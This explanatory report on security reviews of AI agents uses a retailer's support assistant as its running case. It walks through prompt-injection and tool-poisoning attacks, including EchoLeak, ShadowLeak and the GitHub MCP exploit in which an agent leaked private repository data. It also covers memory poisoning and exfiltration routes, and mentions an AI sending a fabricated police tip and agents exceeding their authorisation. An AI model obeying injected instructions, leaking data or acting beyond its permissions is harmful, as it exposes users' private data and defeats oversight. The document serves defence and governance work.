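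*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a second email case, ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, when connected to a user's Gmail, find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might never appear in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. As with EchoLeak, researchers demonstrated the flaw, and there is no public evidence of victims. For each channel, the inventory should record whose machines read the content, because that determines whose logs an investigator will need.

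### Tool results, tool descriptions and skills

An agent reads the results of its tool calls, which can contain text that a stranger wrote. When the retailer's assistant looks up an order, the result may include delivery instructions that the customer typed at checkout.

The model also reads a description of each tool, which explains what the tool does and when to use it. Whoever writes the description can slip in instructions for the agent, a technique called tool poisoning. The agent may read these instructions before it has called the tool.

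Many organisations get tools from other people through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI applications to outside software and data. Programs that offer these tools are called MCP servers. Developers also install skills, which are files of written instructions that teach an agent how to do a job. Skills are unusually hard to check because the organisation wants the agent to obey them, so a reviewer has to tell good instructions from bad ones rather than look for instructions mixed in with data. Noma points out that a monitoring team can see what an agent sends to an MCP server and what comes back. With a skill, the team can see the file load, but can only guess which of its instructions led to a later action.

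The vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, covering MCP servers, skills, and packages from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries for JavaScript and Python code. Infosecurity Magazine reports what it found in the components it flagged as suspicious:

| Found in flagged components | MCP servers | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
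| Code that runs during installation or import | 16% | 0% |

In addition, 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions for agents to send data out. These percentages cover only the flagged components, not all 542,207. The magazine doesn't report how many Ox flagged, so the retailer can't use the figures to estimate the chance that a newly installed server is malicious. They are more useful for deciding what to check, since a scan for code that runs on installation would have caught none of the flagged skills.

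For servers in general, *your ai can be given secret instructions in plain english*, from the vendor Island, reports that about 3.3% of server builds show at least one sign of instructions or output that could manipulate an agent or its user. These signs are not confirmed attacks. Island and Ox measured different things, so the 3.3% figure does not contradict Ox's 22%.

Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. For the other servers, a reviewer can't tell who can write to the channel. Ox also found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, where nobody else could confirm what code was running, and that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. The 82% figure suggests that these percentages describe flagged components, although the article uses the word "flagged" only for the servers' attack figures.

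Approval by a marketplace is weak evidence that a server is safe. OX Security says that nine of eleven MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without any review, and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The program that connects the agent to the server may also do some checking. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) compares seven such programs, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, on features a reviewer could ask about: whether they validate tool descriptions, let users see what a tool call contains, and warn about suspected injection.

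A tool can also change after someone has approved it. Noma notes that organisations often configure MCP servers to fetch the latest version every time an agent loads them, so the current description may differ from the one the reviewer read. Noma considers skills safer in this respect because they are usually fixed files that someone has to update by hand, but this protects an existing installation only until the next update. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the vendor Zenity Labs found attackers had cloned skills and added malicious code later.

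A server's address can also change hands. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that an earlier Ox study of 15,465 MCP servers checked 5,095 hostnames and found that over 2% no longer led anywhere and some were for sale. A buyer could impersonate the server that used to be there.

The usual answer is to fix the version, so that an update reaches the agent only after someone has looked at it. Straiker, another security vendor, recommends this along with turning off automatic updates for systems in use. But fixing the version doesn't help if the tool was malicious from the start, which Ox's 82% suggests is the more common case. Someone has to read the description or the skill before the agent does, which isn't much work for a short file of plain English.

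### Stored memory and messages from other agents

Some agents keep notes between tasks, such as a user's preferences or summaries of past conversations. Siu and colleagues define memory as what persists across tasks and sessions, and this persistence makes it useful to an attacker. Instructions injected through an email can normally affect the agent only while it is reading the email. But if the agent saves them as a user preference, they return in later tasks that have nothing to do with the email.

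The false note then looks like the agent's own knowledge. Suppose the retailer gave its assistant a memory, and an email led it to record that a certain address belongs to the accounts department. The assistant might send invoices there a month later, and an investigator looking at that day's emails would find no attack. Deleting the original email wouldn't remove the note.

A reviewer needs to know what the agent may save, whether each note records where it came from, and whether one person's notes can affect another person's tasks. The survey of vulnerabilities recommends isolating memories to prevent that kind of contamination. In a retroactive review, someone should also read the existing notes, because a new rule about what the agent may save doesn't change what it has already saved.

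Messages from other agents pose a similar problem. If one agent reads public web pages and sends a summary to a second, the second is exposed to web content even if it has no browser. The message should carry the trust level of the least trusted content the first agent read. Cohesity mentions experimental "worms" that exploit such links. An email containing injected instructions makes an assistant send a reply with the same instructions, which then affect the recipient's assistant.

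Agents may also receive content from agents outside the organisation. Straiker describes malicious skills that attackers published on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent extensions, and promoted from agent to agent on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The skills emptied users' cryptocurrency wallets. Few companies have a business reason to let their agents read a social network, so a reviewer who finds such a channel can usually recommend closing it.

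### The support assistant's channels

For the retailer's assistant, the inventory of the original five channels might look like this:

| Channel | Least trusted author | Read automatically? | How long it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbound email | Anyone with the support address | Yes, on arrival | As long as the mailbox keeps it |
| Attachments | Anyone with the support address, or whoever wrote the file they forward | Yes, with the email | As long as the mailbox keeps them |
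| Notes in customer records | Customers, through text that staff or the assistant copied | Yes, whenever the assistant opens the record | Until someone deletes the note |
| Public web pages | Anyone who can publish a page or comment on one | Yes, when the assistant decides to look something up | For the task, unless the assistant copies the text into a note |
| Requests from staff | Staff, or whoever wrote the text they paste in | No, a person starts each one | For the conversation |

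The notes are the entry most likely to surprise the retailer, because its developers probably thought of them as written by staff. Notes last longer than almost anything else the assistant reads. They also connect the channels, since an instruction that arrives by email can end up in a note and affect someone else's task after the email is gone.

The reviewer would add rows for the results and descriptions of the assistant's tools, and for memory if the retailer introduces it. The retailer could then narrow some channels with little loss of usefulness. The assistant could open attachments only when a staff member asks, and read web pages only from the retailer's own site and its couriers' sites. Inbound email has to stay open to strangers because the assistant's job is to answer them, so the remaining protection for that channel has to come from limits on what the assistant may do after reading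 a message.

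## What a review examines: the actions the system may take

Before setting those limits, a reviewer needs to know what the assistant can already do. Its credentials determine which customer records it can open. The retailer's developers may point to its standing instructions, which tell it to discuss an order only with the customer who placed it, but these instructions don't restrict its access. If its credentials open every customer's record, an injected email can expose all of those records if the model disregards that instruction.

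Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes September 2026 guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Writing for companies that already run agents or are building them, they warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and conclude that "the model is never the control." The reviewer therefore sets aside the prompt's instructions and examines the tools, the credentials, the rights the system inherits from its users, and the network.

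### What the system can do in fact

The reviewer checks what inputs each tool accepts, because a tool's name may not show how much it can do. A tool called "search records" might accept only an order number, or it might run any query on the database. The system may also have tools it doesn't need. GitHub (2025), the code-hosting company, gives the example of a developer who needs two tools on its MCP server, one for reading files and one for reading proposed changes. Until December 2025, the server let developers switch on tools only in groups, so getting those two meant loading 27.

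A tool's credentials may allow more than the tool is meant to do. If the retailer's refund tool holds an administrator's key to the payment system, an attacker who finds a bug in the tool may be able to do far more than issue refunds. Tools may also share credentials. AWS explains that the permissions of an agent's execution role, the identity it runs under, apply to everything the agent does. Developers can have the agent obtain temporary credentials with fewer permissions, and can give each tool connection its own credentials. The retailer could then withhold refund permissions from the tool that fetches web pages.

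Many agents also act as the person using them, and software that does this normally gets all of that person's permissions. Oso argues in *Why LLM Authorization is Hard* that this is wrong for a language model, which can misunderstand a request and then repeat the mistake very quickly. WorkOS, which like Oso sells authorisation software, describes a maintenance assistant whose user can delete copies of a live database, though the assistant has no need to. WorkOS would give the assistant only the permissions that are both configured for it and currently held by the user. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* documents a similar product feature, a "role mask" that reduces the user's roles to those on a configured list.

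Network access can allow an agent to take actions that its list of tools doesn't show. An agent that can run code can contact any address its machine can reach, even if no tool is listed for sending data. The reviewer can check for this by trying to reach an outside address from that machine.

If the system is already in use, its logs show which of these permissions it has used. A permission with no recorded use in six months is a good candidate for removal, because few people would miss it and an attacker could still use it.

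### Private data in a public pull request

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read issues and files, and open pull requests, which are proposed code changes. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed that a stranger could use an issue to extract private data.

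In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. They filed an issue on the game complaining that its author deserved more recognition and asking for a chapter about the author, based on the README files in all of the author's repositories. When the account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the private repositories and opened a public pull request containing the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

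Willison points out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that this one server supplied the entire lethal trifecta. The attack did not require a bug in the server. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent could reach private information because the server worked with the user's account. The user's request concerned one public repository, but the credential gave access to all of the user's repositories. If the credential had been limited to the Pacman repository, the model could still have followed the issue's instructions, but it would have found no private information to publish.

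Invariant Labs recommended restricting agents to the repositories they need. It also offered a rule for its product Guardrails that compares each tool call with earlier ones and blocks any call to a different repository. This rule would have stopped the agent before it read the first private README. It would also stop an agent from working in one session on a library and a program that uses it if they are in different repositories, so some developers would need an exception.

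AI agents often seem to have more access than anyone approved. In May and June 2026, 1Password, which sells software for managing credentials, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff, half in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that agents were reaching unapproved data at 41% of organisations. In every category of data, they reached about twice as much as they were allowed to. Excess access can do harm even without an attacker. One executive blamed overly broad permissions for an agent that took data from the wrong system and produced inaccurate reports.

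These figures reflect what employees believe, and Atwell concedes that visibility is so poor that anyone can only make a best guess about what agents are accessing. The survey is therefore better evidence that staff have lost track of their agents' access than of the extent of that access. The same caution applies to the 47% of developers who said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content, because the question did not distinguish attacks from harmless instructions that the agent misapplied.

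### Reading, writing and undoing

For each permission, the reviewer records what the system can read, what it can change, and whether anyone can reverse the change. Read access deserves as much attention as write access, because it sets the limit on what can leak.

Write access can be riskier than it sounds. An assistant that adds a note to a customer's record may later read that note as input. A coding agent may be able to edit the file that contains its standing instructions, and AWS recommends keeping such files under version control so that nobody can tamper with them unnoticed. Write access to backups is worse, because an attacker could delete the copies needed for recovery.

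Whether an action is reversible depends partly on backups. Staff can restore a deleted database from yesterday's copy, but the loss may be permanent if the agent's credentials also give access to that copy. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends backups that nobody can alter, in storage the agent's credentials cannot access. Restoring a backup cannot undo a sent email. The retailer should find out how long it has to cancel a refund, since a payment that staff can stop until the evening is much less dangerous than one that goes out immediately.

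The reviewer also checks when each credential expires. In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers said they gave agents access that persists after the task is finished. In its cloud security benchmark, Microsoft recommends short-lived tokens limited to a particular purpose. These make a stolen credential less useful and stop a forgotten agent from keeping its access for years. They do little against an email containing injected instructions, because the assistant acts on those instructions while its credentials are valid.

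Expiring credentials can also cause outages. A network administrator told 1Password about a major one that began when an agent used an expired credential and nobody noticed until systems broke. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* connects such failures with limited logging, which made the cause hard to trace. An organisation that shortens the life of its credentials should therefore automate their renewal and alert someone when renewal fails.

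### Exit routes

Willison says the ways a tool could pass data to an attacker are "almost limitless". Besides email, web requests and images, they include links that a user clicks, so the retailer's list of exit routes should cover any links in the answers staff see.

The GitHub case shows that data can also leave when a system writes somewhere outsiders can read. A pull request is meant for proposing code, but anyone could read this one. The reviewer therefore asks who can see what the system writes under each write permission. If customers can view part of their record on the retailer's website, a note the system writes there can carry data out.

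A component can also send data out without the model doing anything. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which covers a report by Cisco, describes a software package that imitated an email integration and silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker. An inventory based on the tool's description would have missed the copying.

Microsoft's benchmark recommends that agent functions communicate only with approved endpoints. A network-enforced list of these endpoints can stop a component from contacting an unknown server, but it cannot control what an approved server does next. In EchoLeak, the data left through an approved Microsoft service. The list also cannot control who receives an email, because messages to the courier and to a thief may pass through the same mail server. The email tool itself has to restrict recipients.

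Scanning outgoing data is a weaker control. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its hosted MCP server would scan tool calls to public repositories and block any that contained an exposed secret, such as a password or access key. Most users can bypass the block if they mean to publish the secret. The scan is useful because leaked credentials often have a recognisable form, but a salary or a plan to move abroad does not, so the scan would probably have let the Pacman pull request through.

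### The privilege rule

The assistant has to read strangers' emails, so the reviewer needs a way to decide what the assistant may still do after reading them. David C quotes an "attractively simple" rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A model reading a stranger's email may therefore do only what the stranger could.

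If the model has read content from several people, the rule becomes an intersection:

A = P ∩ D(a₁) ∩ D(a₂) ∩ … ∩ D(aₙ)

During a session, the system may take an action only if its tools and credentials permit it and every author whose content the model has read, including whoever made the request, could take that action directly. Reading more content can therefore shrink the set of allowed actions but never enlarge it.

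Suppose a member of the retailer's staff asks the assistant to deal with a new message, and it then opens an email from a stranger:

| Action | After the staff request | After the stranger's email |
|---|---|---|
| Search customer records | Records that the staff member may open | None |
| Reply to the sender of an email | Yes | Only with information that any member of the public may have |
| Send an email to any address | Yes | No |
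| Issue refunds | Up to the staff member's own limit | No |

Anyone can write to the retailer and receive an answer, so the reply in the second row can reasonably count as something the sender could obtain directly, provided it contains nothing the sender isn't entitled to know. A strict reading of the rule would forbid even this reply, since a stranger cannot send email from the retailer's address. Senders who have logged in to a customer account are entitled to know about their own orders, but a familiar name in the "From" line is not enough, because senders can forge it.

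The formula restricts future actions but doesn't protect data already in the prompt. If the assistant searched the customer database before it opened the email, its reply could include the results. Siu and colleagues address this with a separate requirement, data isolation, under which information may flow only where permissions allow. They also warn that individually safe actions can combine into a violation. The simplest precaution for the retailer is to start a new session for each email, with no other customer's data in it.

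### What the rule forbids, and what splitting the task recovers

The rule, applied in full, prevents the assistant from doing much of the work the retailer wanted it to do. A customer whose parcel is late may be owed a refund, but the assistant cannot look up the order, ask the courier about it or pay the refund. After summarising fifty emails, it can take only the actions that every one of the fifty senders could take. A developer working on private code has a similar problem if the agent needs to read a bug report that a stranger filed on a public library.

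Siu and colleagues would prefer a test that considers context, because the same action can be legitimate or harmful depending on who asked for it and why. A defence that ignores context either blocks useful work or lets attacks through. Their framework would allow a refund that serves an authorised request and refuse one that came from an injected instruction, but it has to identify which input caused the model's action. They define an ideal function that would do this, but do not claim that anyone can build a perfect one. The privilege rule requires knowing only who wrote each input and what permissions they have, which a reviewer can largely establish from the inventory of input channels.

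Splitting the task recovers some of what the rule takes away. AWS recommends separating the agent that carries out trusted actions from the one that reads untrusted content, and giving the reader only the minimum read access. For the retailer, it might work as follows:

1. One model reads the email without access to any tools. It fills in a form with an order number and a problem chosen from a fixed list, such as "late" or "damaged".
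2. Ordinary software checks that the order number has the right format and that the order belongs to the sender's verified account. It rejects anything else.
3. The software looks up the order and sends the delivery status in a prepared reply. If the customer has asked for a refund, it passes the form to a member of staff.

The stranger's wording never reaches anything with access to customer records. An attacker who controls the first model can still enter false information, such as by reporting a late parcel as damaged, but anyone could do the same on a web form. Replacing the form with a free-text summary would remove this protection. Designs such as CaMeL, from Google and ETH Zurich, take this separation much further.

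The form makes the system less flexible. A message saying that the parcel went to a neighbour who has since moved away doesn't fit any category on the list, so a person will have to read it. The retailer can add categories as it learns what customers ask, but each new free-text field would reopen the route the form was meant to close.

GitHub has applied a version of the rule by limiting what the agent reads. Lockdown mode, an optional setting announced in December 2025, withholds public repository content written by people without push access (permission to change the code). A request to read such a person's issue returns an error, and the server leaves their comments out of its results. The agent can then keep more of its privileges because it reads only more trusted authors. Lockdown mode would have kept the malicious issue in the Pacman demonstration away from the model. But it also keeps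 the model from seeing genuine bug reports submitted by the public, which are a large part of what issues are for.

### Checks made outside the model

David C argues that designers should focus on deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do, whatever the model produces. The SANS and AWS guidance describes two such checks that apply at different points in the agent's work.

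The first check happens before the model sees any data. When a user asks a question, the software searches only records the user may open and filters the results before adding them to the prompt. By Rittenhouse and Johnson's test, an agent should not be able to retrieve a record that its user could not open in the normal application. A clever question then cannot make the model reveal a forbidden record, because the record is not in the prompt.

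Filtering content by the user's access rights protects the organisation from its own users better than it protects those users from outsiders. The employee in the EchoLeak case was entitled to see the private files, so such a filter would have let those files into the prompt. The retailer also needs the privilege rule, to account for the email's author.

The second check happens after the model requests an action and before any software carries it out. A policy engine, a program that compares requests with written rules, refuses each tool call unless a rule allows it. Rittenhouse and Johnson consider this "default-deny" arrangement the most important architectural pattern for securing agents. They name two existing engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. Similarly, under Microsoft's benchmark, a manifest should list each function's authorised actions, all other actions should be prohibited,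 and the permissions should be reassessed periodically.

The rules have to cover more than tool names. Arora's *Exfil through an approved tool* notes that the user had approved every tool in the GitHub demonstration, so a list of allowed tools would have allowed the entire attack. For the retailer, a useful rule would allow an email only to the customer who wrote in or the courier handling their order. A refund rule could check the order, the amount and any earlier refund. The policy engine should get these facts from the order system, not from the model's output.

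Default-deny blocks some legitimate tool calls, especially at first. Before enforcing the rules, the retailer could test them against logged tool calls to see which legitimate ones they would have blocked. Staff need a quick way to request a missing rule, or they will press for one broad rule that allows everything.

Checks outside the model can also have bugs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes one in Lockdown mode. When several people shared one running copy of GitHub's server over the web, the server ran everyone's checks with the first user's credentials. A reviewer should therefore test a control with at least two users who have different permissions.

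### Approving single actions

Some actions are worth allowing but too dangerous to automate. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person, however confident the system is, and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Ignoring confidence for high-impact actions makes sense because an email with injected instructions that misleads the model may also make it confident.

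In the GitHub case, Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each tool call by default, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers could avoid the attack by checking carefully. But the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow". People who face dozens of routine requests have good reason to stop reading them. Resilient Cyber (2026), a newsletter, gives some support to the researchers' suspicion. It reports Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its coding agent ran it in auto-approve mode more than 40% of the time.

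Even someone who reads every approval request may not learn enough to judge it. A member of staff who sees only "The assistant wants to send an email. Allow?" can't tell a reply to a customer from a theft of customer data, and is likely to approve it because the assistant sends emails all day. A request to open a pull request on the Pacman game would have looked just as ordinary unless the owner read the contents of the pull request.

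A useful approval request shows the exact recipient, the full text and any attachments, and identifies the incoming message that led to the action. For a refund, it shows the amount, the order and the account that will receive the money. The software should take these details from the pending tool call rather than from the model's description, because a model under an attacker's influence could describe a theft as a routine reply. Approval should cover only that call, so any change to the recipient or the amount requires new approval.

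Microsoft's benchmark recommends training reviewers, giving them the context they need, and limiting review to selected cases to prevent fatigue. It also suggests monitoring approval rates. If the retailer's staff approve 400 refunds in a row within two seconds each, the approval step provides very little protection. The retailer could let small refunds on verified orders go through without staff approval, up to a fixed daily limit, so staff have time to examine large ones. It could also occasionally add an obviously wrong refund to the queue, with payment disabled, to see whether anyone rejects it.

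## What a review examines: who is responsible for the system

Someone at the retailer has to set the daily refund limit, and notice and correct it when staff approve refunds without reading them. If this is nobody's job, the limit will probably stay where a developer set it on launch day. A reviewer therefore asks who approved the system's use, who accepts the remaining risk, who maintains its permissions, who watches its logs, who can stop it, and who is responsible for the parts a supplier provides.

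Each answer should be a person's name. If the retailer answers "the security team", every member can assume a colleague is watching the logs. Published guidance can't supply the names. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) identifies the teams likely to carry out each step but does not prescribe roles or assume a particular structure. The bare minimum in OWASP's *General controls* is an inventory of AI uses and a risk analysis that identifies threats, controls and the people responsible for them. One person can hold several roles, and in a small company may hold most of them.

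### How a missing owner becomes a technical fault

The retailer did not record who approved the assistant's email permission for the courier trial, so the three departments that came to rely on it had no one to ask. If no one has to approve new tools, a developer who can connect one can treat the request as routine. An assistant that passed review when it could only search records might then gain a refund tool without another review.

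The risk owner's job begins when the review ends. If the reviewer recommends limiting outgoing email and the three departments object, someone must have the authority to overrule them, pay for an alternative or accept the risk. Otherwise, the recommendation is not carried out and the system keeps its email permission. The risk owner therefore needs a budget and the power to withdraw the system, so most developers cannot fill the role.

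Credentials stay active after projects end because leaving them active breaks nothing. When an employee leaves, the personnel department usually reminds someone to close their account, but nobody gets a reminder to revoke the assistant's key when a courier trial ends. APRA (2026), the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large firms in late 2025. It found that they had weak controls over retiring AI systems and had not adapted their identity and access management to AI agents. In *Incident Response Preparation AI Systems*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop, Robert Saul (2026), who manages an incident-response team at AWS, recommends cataloguing each system's keys, service accounts and delegated access before anything goes wrong. The retailer could add an owner and an end date to each entry, so that a credential expires unless someone asks to keep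 it.

A supplier's component needs an owner inside the retailer too. A change of model should trigger another review, but only someone who receives the supplier's notices will know the model has changed. APRA found little evidence that firms' contracts specifically covered audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to data handling. The owner should know what the supplier has agreed to in the contract and who to call about a flaw such as EchoLeak.

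### Watching the logs and stopping the system

Whoever monitors the logs must be able to trace an action from the tool call back to the message that led to it. The five-country guidance warns of wrong payments that nobody can trace to a decision. Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) notes that the guidance recommends that developers document agents' actions for this reason.

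Problems can go unnoticed for a long time. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic says the tip went undetected for 72 days. He recommends relying on logs from the system that receives an agent's requests and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. At the retailer, the payment system's list of refunds would be better evidence than the assistant's daily summary.

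Many organisations seem unable to trace or stop their agents reliably. Salt Labs, part of the vendor Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports these results:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Can consistently trace a complete path, from instruction to outcome, across all agents | 12.5% |
| Can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly in use | 17.5% |
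| Found an unauthorised, hidden or misconfigured MCP server in the past 12 months | 33% |
| Confirmed or suspected that an agent took an unintended or unauthorised action in the past 12 months | 49.8% |
| Have agents that chain actions in sequences no single team designed | 77% |

Salt sells security products for agents, and its question about tracing is strict. A company that could trace its refund agent perfectly but not an experimental one would have to answer no. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* presents a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, with comments from the vendor Illumio. The result was much better on a looser question, with 84% claiming visibility into how AI systems access data. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

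If one team owns the agent that reads email and another owns the agent that pays refunds, each team may consider its own agent safe while nobody is responsible for the two agents combined. The reviewer should ask for an owner of the whole path from email to refund.

Most of Salt's respondents could stop an agent only by hand or by taking the application offline. That may be enough for an assistant whose drafts a person must approve, but one that can issue a refund every second also needs an automatic cut-off. The person responsible for stopping the assistant needs both the access and the authority to do so whenever it is running, so that an engineer who has the password doesn't have to find a director first.

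Stopping a system can also do harm. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) discusses attacks the law firm has seen in which companies had to consider revoking service credentials or taking systems offline, even though customers relied on them. Saul recommends working out in advance what the organisation can isolate without breaking its service, and how much damage doing nothing would cause. The retailer's duty manager could have one switch that disables refunds and another that disables the whole assistant. During the review, someone should ask the duty manager to use both and time how long each takes.

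### Ten practices for rogue agents

On 16 October 2026 the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but can also apply to those that deploy them. The table is based on the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, and the last column applies each stage to the retailer.

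| Stage | Practices | Who would act at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls, including least privilege and quick ways to stop an agent. 2. Prepare people to respond, for instance through drills. | Permissions maintainer, risk owner |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and secure them against the agents. | Log watcher |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down unwanted activity and revoke the credentials involved. | Log watcher, duty manager |
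| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Permissions maintainer, risk owner |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. | Risk owner, supplier contact |

The seventh practice covers the decision to restart a system after an incident, which organisations can easily leave to whoever fixed the fault. Before a restart, the operator checks that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying it. The operator also records the remaining risk and who accepted it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want agents to start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

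The agencies' definition of a control incident covers significant "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. It therefore excludes prompt injection. If an injected email causes the retailer's assistant to pay a fraudulent refund, the agencies regard the refund as instructed. Mitiga's co-founder calls this exclusion a blind spot. He also objects that the monitoring practice omits the identities and access tokens that a deployed agent uses, and he wants an inventory that names each agent's owner.

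His second objection is stronger than his first. An attack by email can still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and NIST already has guidance for those. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update it for AI systems, following a workshop where participants said responders need clear responsibilities across vendors and partners. But the duty manager who sees forty unusual refunds at night can't tell whether a stranger's email or the model's own mistake caused them. The retailer needs one procedure for stopping the assistant in either case, and can decide the next day which definition applies.

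### Who should own the risk

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Help Net Security that the business leader who approved a use of an AI agent should be responsible for its outcome. He said the chief information security officer (CISO) should be responsible for the limits on what the agent can access and do, and for how quickly someone can stop it. He thinks security becomes the default owner of business decisions when an organisation names nobody else, which he considers a mistake.

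Making a business leader responsible for the system gives them a reason to weigh its benefits against its harms, because both affect their department. At the retailer, the head of customer service knows what faster replies are worth and would have to explain a leaked customer list. This fails if the leader doesn't understand the risk or expects to change jobs before anything happens. The incentive is also uneven, because faster replies show up in this quarter's figures and an attack may never happen.

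The boundary between outcomes and limits is also not always clear. Suppose the head of customer service wants the assistant to be able to email any address, and the security chief refuses. If security is responsible for the limits, its refusal stands, and it has in effect decided what the business can do with the assistant. Nandakumara's division of responsibility therefore needs a rule for settling disputes.

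An organisation could give security an open veto over the whole system. This suits cases where an error would be severe and irreversible, and the people who want the system can't judge the danger. But it gives the security chief a reason to refuse, because they get the blame for a breach and little credit for shorter queues. Teams that expect a refusal may stop asking, so security knows less about what is running. A veto can also make the business leader feel less responsible, since they can later say that security approved the system.

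A joint committee brings together people who would otherwise each see only part of the problem. APRA says AI risks can cut across areas such as cybersecurity, privacy, procurement and operations, and that firms' existing assurance is often fragmented. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has cited as good practice a firm whose independent ethics panel reviews proposed uses before deployment, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports. But a committee rewards agreement, and its members can each feel only partly responsible for a bad decision. A committee that meets monthly can't stop an agent between meetings, and it may never hear about a tool that someone adds in that time. The FCA still expects senior managers to be personally accountable, so a panel is best used to advise a named person who makes the decision.

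These arguments are about incentives, and nobody in the debate offers figures showing that one arrangement leads to fewer incidents. For the retailer, Nandakumara's division of responsibility is the most workable if two rules are added. Security should be able to switch the assistant off at once and explain afterwards. When the two sides disagree about a permission, that permission should stay off until an executive senior to both decides and signs the decision.

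Nandakumara also says an agent without an identifiable owner shouldn't be in production. This rule is easy to apply before launch. If the system is already in use, switching it off the same day could hurt customers more than leaving it without an owner for a short time, so the reviewer might instead remove its most dangerous permissions and give the business a week to name someone. The lack of an owner is also one reason systems go unreviewed.

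### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators already assign responsibility to individuals. The Australian Government's *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* (2023) sets separate obligations for firms and for "accountable persons", and has a section on taking reasonable steps. According to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Financial Accountability Regime (Minister) Rules 2024* (2024), an individual is an accountable person if their position in or relating to a firm gives them a responsibility that the rules prescribe.

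Under rules that the Australian Government (2024) registered in March 2024, each person's record includes their job title and start date, the position they report to and since when, their responsibilities, and any key functions they hold. The dates are worth copying in an ownership record for an AI system. If an attacker exploits a permission two years after someone granted it, an investigator will want to know who held the job at the time.

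In an April 2026 letter to the firms it regulates, APRA applied its existing standards to AI. It expects them to establish "ownership and accountability across the AI lifecycle", from design to decommissioning, and to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses. Most firms recognised that the existing standards applied, but few had put governance into practice. APRA said it would take stronger supervisory action, and where appropriate pursue enforcement, against firms that fail to manage AI risks adequately. In November, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said two of the regulator's three concerns about AI had escalated (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*).

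Nandakumara describes APRA as expecting a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. APRA's letter requires ownership, but not a separate named owner for each system. A bank might satisfy it by making one executive responsible for fifty agents, even if that executive couldn't say what any one of them can do. A security review needs to identify someone who knows the particular system.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026 but created no new rules. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says firms should be able to explain who oversees AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. The FCA also expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

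Buying a system doesn't transfer responsibility for it to the supplier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the FCA's examples cover tools from suppliers and those inside other products. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA said in later guidance on agents that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build a system or buy it.

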